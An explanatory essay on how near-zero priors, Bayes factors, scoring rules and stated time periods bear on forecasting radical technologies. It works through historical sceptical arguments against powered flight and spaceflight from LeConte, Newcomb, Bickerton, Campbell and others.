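# Near-zero priors, intuition and analysis in forecasting transformative technologies

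## What a near-zero prior claims, and how much evidence would overturn it

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before considering a particular body of evidence. Many people start very close to zero when the claim is that a radical new technology will arrive. An educated person in 1850, asked whether anyone would fly a powered machine within sixty years, might well have answered "practically no chance", and one in 1900 might have said the same about spaceflight. A powered aeroplane flew in 1903, and a satellite reached orbit in 1957. Some people now give this answer about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person.

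Being wrong does not make these two answers unreasonable. Very unlikely things sometimes happen, and flight and spaceflight come to mind because they happened, while the wild ideas of 1850 that came to nothing are harder to remember. The question is what "practically no chance" commits a person to, and what evidence would have changed that person's mind. "Near zero" here means well under 1% for a stated event in a stated period. A few percent is also low, but it would take much less evidence to overturn.

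### Where a starting number comes from

The posterior is the probability a person holds after taking the evidence into account. The rules of probability determine how to get from a prior to a posterior, but they leave the choice of prior largely open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a long-running division over which priors are acceptable. Subjective Bayesians permit any prior that fits coherently with a person's other probabilities. Objective Bayesians also want the prior to be free of bias, which roughly means spreading probability evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason not to. An even split between "it will come" and "it will not" would give every imagined machine a 50% chance, so forecasters of technology usually look for a better way to choose a prior.

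One place to look is a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to learn from. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls a team that was writing a school textbook on decision making. The members privately estimated that they would need about two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, who had also guessed about two years, how comparable teams had fared. The expert realised that about 40% of those teams had never finished and that the rest had all taken at least seven years. The book took eight years. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky came to use “inside view” for forecasting from the details of the case and “outside view” for forecasting from the record of similar cases. Kahneman treats the close match between that record and the result as a fluke,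 and argues only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

In that story the inside view was too optimistic, and *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) finds the same fault in it. With a radical technology, the outside view often produces the low number, which depends heavily on the choice of reference class. A flying machine in 1850 could be classed with the contraptions that inventors had promised and never delivered, or with the things that animals already did and that engineers might learn to do by other means. These two classes may have different base rates.

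The distinction between intuition and analysis is separate from the one between inside and outside views. An intuition is a judgement reached without explicit steps that someone else could check. Fundamental analysis is explicit reasoning from physical limits, required resources, bottlenecks and measured trends about whether and when people can build something. Kahneman's team took an inside view intuitively. An engineer who calculates the power a wing needs also takes an inside view, but a colleague can correct the calculation. We can't tell from the estimate alone which of these sources produced "practically no chance".

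### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster in 1850 gives powered flight by 1910 a chance of 1 in 10,000, which is odds of 1 to 9,999. She then learns that engines are becoming much lighter for their power. She judges that such progress had a 50% chance of appearing if flight arrives by 1910 and a 20% chance if it does not. The Bayes factor is 0.5 divided by 0.2, or 2.5. Multiplying her odds by 2.5 raises her probability to about 1 in 4,000, which she would still call "practically no chance" in conversation.

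To reach even odds, she needs a Bayes factor of about 10,000. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each weak on its own at 2.5 to 1, would nearly provide it. Together they multiply to about 9,540, which brings her to 49%.

The exact size of a near-zero prior therefore matters a great deal. Evidence with a combined Bayes factor of 1,000 raises a prior of 1% to about 91%, a prior of 1 in 10,000 to about 9%, and a prior of one in a million to only about 0.1%. Three people with these priors would have sounded much the same before the evidence came in, but afterwards one would be nearly convinced, another would think the matter worth watching, and the third would have barely changed their mind.

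Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which is why Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, describes log odds as units of the strength of evidence. In base 10, the 1850 forecaster's log odds start at about −4, and each piece of evidence adds about 0.4.

The sum is right only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, which means that once we know whether the claim is true, one piece doesn't make another more or less likely. Neyman illustrates the danger with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Two experts forecast tomorrow's toss. Each has seen one earlier toss come up heads and has raised their probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3. The right combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same toss and 3/4 if they saw different ones.

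Even the second answer is lower than simple multiplication would give. Each head on its own has a Bayes factor of 2, and two factors of 2 would take even odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. But the two tosses are still connected through the coin's bias, so the second head adds a factor of only 1.5. Evidence about technology is often connected in this way. Ten newspaper reports of one promising experiment amount to one piece of evidence, and leave the forecaster at 1 in 4,000. If her ten items really come from three separate developments, with a factor of 2.5 for each, she gets to about 1 in 640. Anyone who claims to have overturned a near-zero prior with many pieces of modest evidence has to show that they didn't count the same evidence many times.

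A single piece of strong evidence can overturn a near-zero prior. A lottery ticket may have one chance in ten million of winning, but its holder can be fairly sure of having won after seeing the number in one newspaper, because a newspaper would very rarely print exactly that number by mistake. Seeing an aeroplane overhead would likewise have overturned a near-zero prior on flight. But evidence this strong tends to arrive only with the technology itself, and forecasters have to rely on earlier evidence, which is mostly weaker.

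### Zero, and the cost of confident error

A prior of exactly zero differs from any small prior because no evidence can raise it. Zero times any Bayes factor is zero. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, the statistician Dennis Lindley (1980) thought it "unreasonably rigid to fly in the face of all evidence" in this way. He proposed a further requirement that when a quantity can take only finitely many values, no possible value should have probability zero. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's advice to the Church of Scotland to remember that it might be wrong. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains that zero is infinitely far down the logarithmic scale, so a person could have reached it only through infinitely strong evidence.

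Lindley showed that an assumption can assign a probability of zero without stating it. A scientist who is certain that a sequence of zeros and ones comes from fair coin tosses will see a hundred zeros in a row and still give the next digit a 50% chance of being a one, because her model leaves out the possibility of a biased coin. Lindley accepted that people must work with simplified models, as long as they are ready to abandon them when the data look strange. He made an exception for logic. Once a calculation has established the millionth digit of pi, the other nine candidates may have probability zero.

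Philosophers dispute the general form of the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who spreads her belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin. She must assign zero probability to the coin being exactly fair, because that is one point among infinitely many, and this doesn't look incoherent. The objection has little force against Lindley's version, which he limited to finite sets of values. "Someone flies by 1910" has only two values, true and false.

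People who say "zero" may not mean it strictly. In *Quantum probability updating from zero prior (by-passing Cromwell's rule)*, Basieva, Pothos and colleagues (2017) gave participants a story about stolen jewels in which the victim's husband and son were beyond suspicion. Participants estimated probabilities of guilt, then learned that the husband or the son had a strong motive. In 20% of cases they went from zero to high confidence in one step. The researchers model such jumps with the mathematics of quantum theory, but a simpler explanation is that "zero" often meant "not worth considering so far". If so, the person who said "practically no chance" in 1850 may have had no definite number in mind.

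Scoring rules show how much a forecaster risks by giving a near-zero probability. Under the logarithmic score, which *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) traces to a 1952 proposal by the statistician I. J. Good, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. The score is proper, meaning that she expects to do best by reporting exactly what she believes. If flight arrives, a forecast of 1% scores −4.6 (in natural logarithms), a forecast of 1 in 10,000 scores −9.2, and a forecast of zero scores minus infinity. If flight does not arrive, the first two score −0.01 and −0.0001. Lowering a forecast from 1% to 1 in 10,000 therefore gains about 0.01 if flight does not arrive and loses 4.6 if it does. Of the two forecasts, she should choose the lower only if she believes the chance is below about 1 in 460.

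The other common rule, the Brier score, penalises the squared distance between forecast and outcome. If flight arrives, the penalty is 0.98 for a forecast of 1% and almost 1 for a forecast of one in a million, so the score hardly separates the two. Neyman recommends the logarithmic score when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters. In practice, people often limit its penalty for very low forecasts. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) clips every forecast at one in a million before scoring it, which keeps the penalty finite. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, warns that the logarithmic score is no longer proper with a floor of 1 in 1,000. Below the floor, lowering the forecast adds no penalty if the event happens and slightly improves the score if it does not, so a forecaster who believes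 the probability is 1 in 2,000 does best to report zero.

An essay on the blog Slate Star Codex describes a bet in which being right about an extremely confident statement earns small change and being wrong costs a million dollars. Most people would take that bet on tomorrow's sunrise, but fewer would take it on how a technology will develop over a century. A prior of 1 in 10,000 implies that a person could make 10,000 such forecasts, about machines as poorly understood as flight was in 1850, and expect to be wrong about once.

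### Four claims behind one number

People who give a near-zero number seldom feel that they are making so strong a claim. *Overconfident Pessimism*, an essay on technology forecasting, suggests why: "AI will not be invented soon" feels like the same healthy doubt that a scientist applies to "AI will be invented soon", although it is a confident prediction too. Part of the trouble is that the same small number can express any of four claims:

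1. The technology is impossible.
2. It will not arrive in this period.
3. It will not arrive by this route.
4. It will not have the predicted effect.

The claim that a technology is impossible is much the strongest of the four. Anyone who believes it must accept the other three, but a person can hold any of those and still think the technology is possible. The chance that human flight is possible at all cannot be lower than the chance that someone flies by 1910, and that cannot be lower than the chance that someone flies by 1910 with flapping wings, or that air travel has emptied the railways by 1910. A narrow enough event deserves a tiny probability almost automatically, but it is a mistake to apply that probability to the broad event as well.

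Experts know particular routes to a technology well, so they can easily mistake doubts about one route for doubts about the technology itself. Proving that no one can fly by flapping wings rules out one route to flight, but an inventor needs only one that works. If five routes each have a 1% chance and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 4.9%. If all five depend on the same light engine, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and that chance may be little more than 1%.

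Doubt about a technology's effects can be mistaken for doubt about the technology itself, because the two probabilities are multiplied when a prediction covers both. Suppose someone thinks that flight has a 20% chance of arriving by 1910 and that, if it arrives, it has a 1 in 200 chance of emptying the railways by then. Her probability that both will happen is 1 in 1,000. A listener who takes that as her probability for flight alone will underestimate it by a factor of 200.

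The four claims also differ in what evidence bears on them. A small model aircraft that flew across a field under its own power would nearly refute the claim of impossibility. It would shift a forecast of timing by a moderate factor and barely change a forecast about the future of the railways.

### Why the period must be stated

In the days before an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 struck near the Italian city of L'Aquila, seismologists put the chance of one at a level comparable to 1 in 1,000, according to *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021). If the chance were 1 in 1,000 every week, the chance of at least one such earthquake in 50 years would be about 93%, so the low number alone would not have shown that the place was safe.

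If an event has probability *p* of happening in each year, given that it has not happened already, the chance that it happens within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that it does not happen in any of those years.

| Chance per year | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
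| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |

A person who gives flight a 1 in 1,000 chance each year gives it about a 5% chance over half a century. Both numbers express the same belief, although the first is near zero and the second is merely low. A prior of 1 in 1,000 for the whole half-century needs a Bayes factor of about 1,000 to reach even odds, while a prior of 5% needs only about 20. Two people can argue about "one in a thousand" without noticing that one means next year and the other means the next several decades.

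The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays the same, but for a technology it seldom does, because engines improve and more people try. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 a year for 25 years and then 1 in 100 a year for the next 25, the total over the 50 years is about 22%. A forecaster who assumed that the first year's chance would hold throughout would have estimated 0.5%.

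## Powered flight in 1850 and spaceflight in 1900: what could have been known

People had been flying in balloons since 1783, when the Montgolfier brothers' hot-air balloon carried two men over Paris. Hydrogen balloons soon followed. A balloon rises because it weighs less than the air it displaces, and it drifts with the wind. By 1850 nobody had yet flown in a powered machine heavier than air, and a sceptic at the time would have given this practically no chance of happening.

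### Flight as it looked in 1850

People in 1850 could have known that no law of physics forbids heavier-than-air flight, because birds are heavier than air and they fly. This did not establish that anything as heavy as a person could fly, since the heaviest flying birds weigh only about 40 pounds.

By 1850 George Cayley, a Yorkshire landowner and engineer, had worked on flight for half a century. In 1799 he sketched a machine with a fixed wing to hold it up, separate paddles to drive it forward and a tail to steer it. Most earlier inventors had copied the flapping wing, which has to lift and propel at once. Cayley then measured the lift on inclined surfaces by whirling them on a long arm, flew model gliders, and published his results in a three-part paper, *On Aerial Navigation* (1809–1810). In 1849 one of his gliders carried a boy for a few yards.

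A fixed wing stays up by pushing air downwards as it moves. Its lift is proportional to its area and to the square of its speed, so a small wing can carry a large weight if it goes fast enough. But speed takes power, and the wing has to carry the engine too. Cayley saw as early as 1809 that he lacked an engine that produced more power for its weight than muscle does.

The engines of 1850 were far too heavy to power an aeroplane. Octave Chanute, an American engineer who advised the Wright brothers, later reported that the steam engine Henri Giffard put into an airship in 1852 weighed 462 pounds and gave 3 horsepower, while model flying machines had sustained between 30 and 55 pounds per horsepower (Chanute 1904). Giffard's engine could therefore have held up at most 165 pounds, about a third of its own weight. Someone in 1850 with these numbers would have been right to say that no existing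 engine was light enough. To claim that no engine ever would be, they would have needed a further argument about how light an engine can become, and engineers had been making steam engines lighter for decades.

At least one writer of the time distinguished the prospects of existing flying machines from the prospects of flight itself. In an 1848 *Scientific American* article on flying machines, excerpted by the bookseller Ptak (2021), the writer expected nothing from the machines of the day but thought "the navigation of the air" would "certainly be ranked" among the discoveries of the age. The prediction gives no date, and its wording is loose enough to include steerable balloons.

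### Lighter engines and the problem of control

In 1868 the English inventor John Stringfellow won a prize for a steam engine that weighed 13 pounds with its boiler and produced slightly more than one horsepower (Scientific American, *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?*, 1869). The table compares it with engines from Chanute's survey and the two American petrol engines of 1903.

| Engine | Year | Pounds per horsepower |
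|---|---|---|
| Giffard, steam, airship | 1852 | 154 |
| Stringfellow, steam, exhibition | 1868 | 12 |
| Tissandier, electric, airship | 1884 | 411 |
| Renard and Krebs, electric, airship | 1885 | 130 |
| Ader, steam, aeroplane | 1897 | 7 |
| Langley, petrol, aeroplane | 1903 | 4 |
| Wright brothers, petrol, aeroplane | 1903 | 15 |

The figures are not strictly comparable. Stringfellow's, for example, excludes the weight of water and fuel and is based on the power at the piston. But they are good enough to show that the Wrights did not succeed by having the lightest engine for its power. Clément Ader's engine weighed about half as much per unit of power, and his aeroplane failed its tests for the French army six years before theirs flew.

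Experiments in the 1890s had also shown that a powered machine could produce enough lift to fly. In 1894 Hiram Maxim, an American-born inventor working in England, ran a steam-driven machine weighing 8,000 pounds along a railway track, with a second track above to hold it down. At 36 miles an hour the air carried its whole weight, and on the last run the machine tore up about 100 feet of the upper track. Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew steam-driven models for about three quarters of a mile in 1896. Chanute thought that the full-sized machines of Maxim, Ader and Langley had all failed because they were not stable enough in the air.

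Someone following the field could have known well before 1903 that balance was a central problem. Chanute's *Aeroplanes* (1893) calls equilibrium the most difficult problem and perhaps the most important one, and credits the German engineer Otto Lilienthal with beginning to tackle it. Lilienthal made some 2,000 glides from hillsides before a gust killed him in 1896. He balanced by swinging his body, as did Percy Pilcher in Britain, who also died in a fall. Chanute proposed moving the wing surfaces instead. The Wrights took this furthest, twisting the wings to control roll. They practised on gliders for three years before they added an engine and propellers of their own design.

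A careful reader in 1901 could have found full-scale lift in Maxim's trial, sufficient power in Ader's engine and partial control in the gliders, but no machine had combined all three. This was strong evidence that powered flight was possible, but weak evidence about when it would happen. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for another fifty years.

### LeConte's fifty-pound limit

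Some of the best-known sceptics did analyse the problem. Joseph LeConte, a geologist at the University of California, published an argument in 1888 that a Utah newspaper reprinted from Popular Science. It has three steps:

1. No animal heavier than about 50 pounds can fly. Natural selection has worked on flight for ages and has never passed that limit.
2. An animal is a far more effective machine than any that people can hope to build, so a flying machine cannot exceed 50 pounds either.
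3. A flying machine with its fuel and engineer must weigh at least 300 or 400 pounds.

LeConte concluded that a true flying machine was physically impossible. His first step was about right for living birds, although many palaeontologists put the extinct flying reptile *Quetzalcoatlus* at over 400 pounds. His third step was right, since the Wrights' Flyer of 1903 weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot.

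The second step failed because an inventor doesn't have to match a bird overall, though the bird may well be the better machine. An aeroplane's wings don't have to flap, fold or grow from an egg as a bird's do, so they can be much larger for the weight they carry. The Flyer had about 510 square feet of wing, or one square foot for every 1.5 pounds, while a Canada goose carries about 4 pounds on each square foot. According to the 1869 article in Scientific American, a wild goose often weighed more than Stringfellow's whole apparatus but used vastly less power in flight than the apparatus's engine produced. LeConte's premise about machines was therefore open to doubt nineteen years before he published it.

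The *Scientific American* article then made a similar mistake about wings. The French physicist Coulomb had calculated that a man needed a supporting surface of about 2.5 million square feet. Experiments had since shown that 269 square feet would let a man descend safely from a great height, so Coulomb was wrong by a factor of about 9,000. The article's author accepted the smaller figure but argued that the beams holding out such a wing would have to be as light and stiff for their size as a goose quill. He knew of no such material and concluded that "until such materials are discovered man will not fly".

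This is true of a wing in which each beam has to be stiff enough by itself. Bridge builders already knew how to get stiffness from struts and diagonal ties. Chanute, who had built railway bridges, used this method to brace two wings, one above the other, on his 1896 glider. The Wrights did the same with spruce, cotton cloth and steel wire, none of which were new materials.

### Newcomb's cube and square

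The most quoted argument is that of Simon Newcomb, one of the most famous astronomers in America. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), he imagined two flying machines of the same design, one twice the size of the other in every dimension. The larger weighs eight times as much, because weight scales with volume, but has only four times the wing surface. He reckoned that its engine would have between four and eight times the power. Making the parts thinner would save weight but lose strength. He concluded that the first machine to succeed would be the smallest possible one, "the handiwork of a watchmaker", and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

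Newcomb thought inventors needed a new metal or a new force to build a flying machine that could carry a man. A sheet of the metal 20 metres square and a millimetre thick would have to be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton. An aluminium sheet of that size weighs about 1.08 tonnes, which is close to his limit, but it would be too floppy. He did not consider that a braced frame could supply the stiffness and cloth could form the surface.

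Newcomb published a fuller version in a weekly magazine, the *Independent*, in October 1903, and it forms the last chapter of his *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). He calls it a law of nature which we are bound to accept that weight grows with the cube of a machine's length and wing area with the square. The geometry is correct, but the premise that the air's supporting power grows only with the wing's area is false. It also grows with the square of the speed, and Newcomb knew this, because a few pages earlier he had explained that a slightly tilted plane can bear any required weight if it moves fast enough.

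His doubling example gives a different result once speed is included. The larger machine has twice as much weight on each square foot of wing, so it has to fly faster by a factor of the square root of 2, or about 1.41. If the shape stays the same, the power needed is proportional to weight times speed, so it rises by a factor of 8 × 1.41, or about 11.3. An engine eight times as heavy must therefore produce about 41% more power per pound. This is a real disadvantage of size, but better engines can offset it, and engines were improving quickly. A tenfold gain in power per pound, roughly the difference between Giffard's engine and the Wrights', is enough for more than six successive doublings.

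The animals that Newcomb cited as support are also evidence against him. The 1869 *Scientific American* article reports measurements by a Frenchman, de Lucy, of wing area in insects and birds. The Australian crane weighs 339 times as much as the sparrow, yet it flies with a seventh of the wing surface per pound. Newcomb's rule gives the same ratio for two animals of the same shape, since the cube root of 339 is almost exactly 7.

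The inventor Alexander Graham Bell had objected that a builder could change the design as the machine grew, in effect combining many small machines. Newcomb agreed that this was "quite true", and said that his law applied only to machines on the same model. He could therefore no longer claim to have ruled out flying machines in general. He also mentioned a kind of helicopter, with two sets of sails whirling in opposite directions on a vertical axis. He said he did not know why more people had not tried this design, and he made no calculation for it.

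Newcomb's essay also contains two arguments that don't depend on size. He first asked how an aviator moving at several hundred feet a second could stop, since he falls once he slows down. The Flyer needed an airspeed of only about 45 feet a second. Lilienthal had repeatedly landed on his feet by tilting his wing up at the last moment, and Langley's models had come down undamaged after each flight. Newcomb also took an outside view, suspecting that flight was like squaring the circle, which mathematicians had failed to do for centuries before proving it impossible. He wrote that people had almost never solved an old problem without some agency of which their predecessors had no conception. But the proof about the circle covered every possible construction with ruler and compass, while the evidence against flight was only a list of failures, and the recent attempts were getting closer to success.

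Newcomb concluded that "no possible combination of known substances", machinery and forces could make a practicable machine for flying long distances, and he considered the demonstration "as complete as it is possible for the demonstration of any physical fact". The Wrights' longest flight on 17 December 1903 covered 852 feet, so it did not refute his literal claim about long distances. Harry Atwood's 1911 flight from St. Louis to New York did, and Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* opens by recalling Newcomb's words. Newcomb's claim was also conditional, because he allowed that the twentieth century might discover new natural forces that would carry people between continents. A cruder remark attributed to him, that flight is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", has no known source, according to Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb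 Quotes*.

The *New York Times* was more confident on much less evidence. Langley's full-sized machine fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903, and two days later the paper ran an editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. Its writer supposed that a bird might need a thousand years to become fit for flight if it started with rudimentary wings, and ten thousand if it started with none. Mathematicians and mechanics might then manage it in "from one million to ten million years". He gave no reason for multiplying by a thousand. The tone is mocking, so this was hardly a considered forecast, but it presents an intuition as if it were a calculation. He did make one serious point, that workshops could not build to the precision that the equations demanded. The Wrights dealt with this problem by building a machine that the pilot could correct in the air.

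The Wrights flew 69 days after the editorial, according to *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule*, by the Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA). By then Langley had failed a second time. On 10 December, a week before the Wrights flew, another *Times* editorial urged him to stop wasting his time and money on airships (quoted in Futility Closet's *Pie in the Sky*, 2011).

### Spaceflight as it looked in 1900

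A sceptic in 1900 could find no spaceflight pioneer comparable to Cayley or Lilienthal, but much of the relevant physics was older than their work. Newton had shown that a projectile moving sideways fast enough would circle the Earth. Rockets were centuries old, and in 1861 William Leitch of Queen's University in Ontario had described using one to reach space. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the rocket equation, which uses only physics known in 1900 to calculate how much speed a rocket can gain from its propellant.

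A rocket moves forward by throwing mass backward. Suppose it throws out 1% of its mass at an exhaust speed of 3 km/s. Momentum has to balance, so the rest of the rocket gains about 1% of 3 km/s, or 30 metres a second. Throwing out 1% of what remains adds about another 30 metres a second, and so on. Adding up these gains in ever smaller steps gives the rocket equation:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

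Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the mass ratio is the starting mass divided by the final mass. Each further gain in speed equal to the exhaust speed multiplies this ratio by about 2.7. A spacecraft in low orbit moves at about 7.8 km/s, and its rocket must supply roughly another 1.6 km/s to overcome gravity and air resistance during the climb, for a total of about 9.4 km/s.

| Exhaust speed | Typical of | Mass ratio for 9.4 km/s | Share of starting mass left |
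|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 km/s | ordinary powder rocket | about 40 trillion | practically none |
| 1 km/s | better powder rocket | about 12,000 | 0.008% |
| 2.4 km/s | Goddard's best powder tests | about 50 | 2% |
| 3 km/s | kerosene and liquid oxygen | about 23 | 4.4% |
| 4.4 km/s | liquid hydrogen and oxygen | about 8.5 | 12% |

So the answer depends overwhelmingly on the exhaust speed. The American physicist Robert Goddard measured it and, in *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* (1919), reported about 0.3 km/s for ordinary rockets and up to 2.4 km/s for smokeless powder in a steel chamber with a tapered nozzle. Air & Space's *The Misunderstood Professor* points out that the average person in 1920 knew rockets only as fireworks that rose about 100 feet. Such a person was right to think that a firework would never reach orbit, whatever its size.

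A chemist in 1900 could have calculated the upper end of the table without building anything. Burning hydrogen with oxygen releases about 13.4 million joules per kilogram of the mixture. If all of that energy went into the motion of the exhaust, it would leave at about 5.2 km/s. A rocket using this fuel would then need a mass ratio of at least about 6 to reach orbit. James Dewar had liquefied hydrogen in 1898, and Tsiolkovsky proposed burning it with liquid oxygen in his 1903 paper.

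A rocket with a mass ratio of 23 is still hard to build, because only 4.4% of its starting mass is left for tanks, engines and payload. If tanks and engines make up 10% of a fuelled rocket's weight without its payload, a single-stage rocket with an exhaust speed of 3 km/s cannot reach orbit even with nothing on board. Staging solves this problem by dropping empty tanks on the way. If two stages each supply 4.7 km/s, each needs a mass ratio of only 4.8 and can carry about 12% of its starting mass as payload. The first stage's payload is the loaded second stage, so 12% of 12%, or about 1.5% of the total starting mass, reaches orbit as payload. The rocket that carried Yuri Gagarin into orbit in 1961 weighed roughly 280 tons, and his spacecraft weighed 4.7 tons, or about 1.7% of that.

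In 1900, known physics showed that spaceflight was possible and what kind of rocket it would take, but not when it would happen. Nobody had built a liquid-fuel rocket engine, and when Goddard first flew one, in March 1926, it lifted a 10-pound rocket 41 feet. The cost was also unknown. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who campaigned for spaceflight from the 1930s, admitted that he and his friends would have given up had they known it would cost billions. *Quotes* (Arsov, 2025) reproduces that admission and the dates from a novel Clarke wrote in 1947, which were 1970 for the first crewed satellites and 1978 for the Moon landing. Most people thought him wildly optimistic, but both came nine years sooner.

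### Bickerton and Campbell

In 1926 A. W. Bickerton, a professor and popular science writer, called a rocket to the Moon basically impossible, in a passage that Arsov reproduces with Clarke's commentary. He argued that a projectile needs a speed of 7 miles a second to escape the Earth, and that each gram has an energy of 15,180 calories at that speed. Nitroglycerine, which he called our most violent explosive, holds less than 1,500 calories per gram. He concluded that it has only a tenth of the energy needed to lift itself out of the Earth's gravity, even with nothing to carry.

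Bickerton's figure for the energy needed to escape Earth is correct, but Clarke found two errors in how Bickerton used it. First, a rocket's fuel needs to be energetic but not violent, and kerosene with liquid oxygen holds much more energy per pound than nitroglycerine. The more serious error is the assumption that the explosive has to escape too. A rocket burns most of its fuel near the ground and leaves the exhaust behind, so a pound of payload can use the energy of many pounds of fuel.

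Under the rocket equation, Bickerton's own numbers imply a large rocket, not an impossible one, although nitroglycerine would be a poor choice of fuel. If all of its 1,500 calories per gram went into the exhaust, the exhaust speed would be about 3.5 km/s. Reaching 7 miles (11.3 km) a second would then take a mass ratio of about 24, before any losses. Clarke wrote that Bickerton's figures implied at least ten pounds of explosive for each pound of payload. The rocket equation gives a higher ratio because the exhaust carries off part of the energy. When Bickerton wrote, Tsiolkovsky's equation had been in print for 23 years and Goddard's report for seven.

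J. W. Campbell, a Canadian professor (not the science-fiction editor of the same name), did use a rocket calculation. In a 1941 paper in the *Philosophical Magazine*, he concluded that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off for every pound it carried to the Moon and back. That is a mass ratio of about 2 billion. By the rocket equation, at an exhaust speed of 3 km/s, this ratio corresponds to a total speed change of about 64 km/s. A journey to the Moon's surface and back takes about 18 km/s if the rocket climbs quickly and the returning capsule brakes in the Earth's atmosphere, which requires a mass ratio of only about 400. The speed change implied by Campbell's result is about three and a half times too large, which makes the take-off mass about five million times too large.

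Campbell's algebra was sound. The excess came from his flight plan, which combined a wasteful path with an acceleration so low that the rocket used most of its fuel holding itself up. Every minute, a hovering rocket uses up about 0.6 km/s of the total speed change its fuel can provide. In 16 minutes it uses as much as it would need to reach orbit. Clarke, in a passage that Arsov (2015) reproduces, called slow escape under a continuous force "excessively wasteful of energy".

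A better flight plan was already in print. In 1938 the British Interplanetary Society, a group of spaceflight enthusiasts, designed a ship to take three people to the Moon for fourteen days and bring them back. According to Long (2013), it was to weigh no more than 1,000 tons at lift-off and return a final payload of half a ton, or a little under one ton at lift-off per pound returned. That is about a million times less than Campbell's figure. The design had flaws and relied on partly hypothetical propellants, but Apollo 11 later needed only about a quarter of a ton at take-off for each pound of the capsule that came home. Time's *Interplanetary Travel* calculates that a 100-ton ship would need nearly 8,000 tons of petrol and liquid oxygen to leave the Earth on a one-way trip. With an exhaust velocity of 3 km/s, that much propellant would give a velocity change of 13.2 km/s, enough to escape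 with a margin for losses.

### Clarke's two failures

*Hazards of Prophecy* (Clarke, 1962) sorts wrong verdicts of "impossible" into two kinds. A failure of nerve happens when the forecaster has all the relevant facts but cannot accept what they imply. A failure of imagination happens when the forecaster handles the known facts correctly but does not admit that vital ones may still be undiscovered. Clarke's example of the second is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that astronomers could never learn what the stars are made of. The spectroscope, which identifies elements by the light they give off, later made this possible.

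Comte fits his class well, but Newcomb is harder to place. Clarke made him a leading case of failed nerve and wrote that he "simply lacked the courage" to face facts already in print. In the preceding chapter, among the extracts in Arsov, Clarke says instead that Newcomb did not understand the basic principles of aerodynamics. The essays support this second explanation much better. Newcomb was bold enough to imagine ships that cancel gravity, and he recommended a serious study of airships at least 200 feet across and 800 feet long, correctly reasoning that floating craft gain from size. His mistake was to leave speed out of a calculation that needed it.

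Some of the facts needed for flight had also not been published. The Wrights found in 1901 that the published figures for lift were unreliable, so they measured their own in a wind tunnel. They had still not made their method of control public when Chanute wrote in 1904. A critic in 1903 could have known that Maxim had achieved lift and that Ader had a light engine, but could not have read how to keep an aeroplane level and turn it. Newcomb's error was therefore partly of each kind, and it also included a mistake in reasoning that fits neither.

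Spaceflight fits Clarke's first class better, because Tsiolkovsky, Goddard and the German-speaking pioneer Hermann Oberth had published the essentials by the 1920s. The astronomer Richard Woolley seems a fair example. In 1936 he reviewed a book on rockets for the journal *Nature* and dismissed its plans as "essentially impracticable". Its author had pointed out that people once thought aeroplanes impossible too, and Woolley replied that the analogy was misleading. He had reason to distrust it, since the success of one doubted machine shows little about another. But twenty years later, after the V-2 missile and the announcement of an American satellite programme, he called space travel "utter bilge", and Sputnik was launched the following year. Bickerton and Campbell, by contrast, made faulty assumptions that a colleague could have corrected with a short calculation.

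Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, told a Senate committee in December 1945 that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible for many years". The Soviet Union fired a missile over a longer distance in 1957, though whether twelve years refutes "many years" is debatable. *Nature*'s reviewer of Oberth's book in 1924 had made a forecast that was even harder to prove wrong. He would not rule out that people might carry out the scheme before the human race became extinct.

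In a talk given around 1970, Clarke extended "failure of imagination" to include the British Post Office engineer who saw no need for the telephone because Britain had plenty of messenger boys. The engineer accepted that the telephone worked but misjudged its effect. The term therefore covers both undiscovered physics and unforeseen demand, which call for quite different evidence.

Most of the calculating sceptics mistook one route to a technology for the technology itself, a fault that neither of Clarke's terms describes. LeConte ruled out a machine that was worse than a bird in every respect, and the *Scientific American* writer ruled out a wing on unbraced beams. Newcomb ruled out a small flyer enlarged without any change of shape. Bickerton's calculation holds for a projectile that carries all its explosive with it, and Campbell's for a rocket that climbs too slowly. Each result was true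 of the design it described, so each sceptic could have reached a defensible conclusion while keeping most of the arithmetic.

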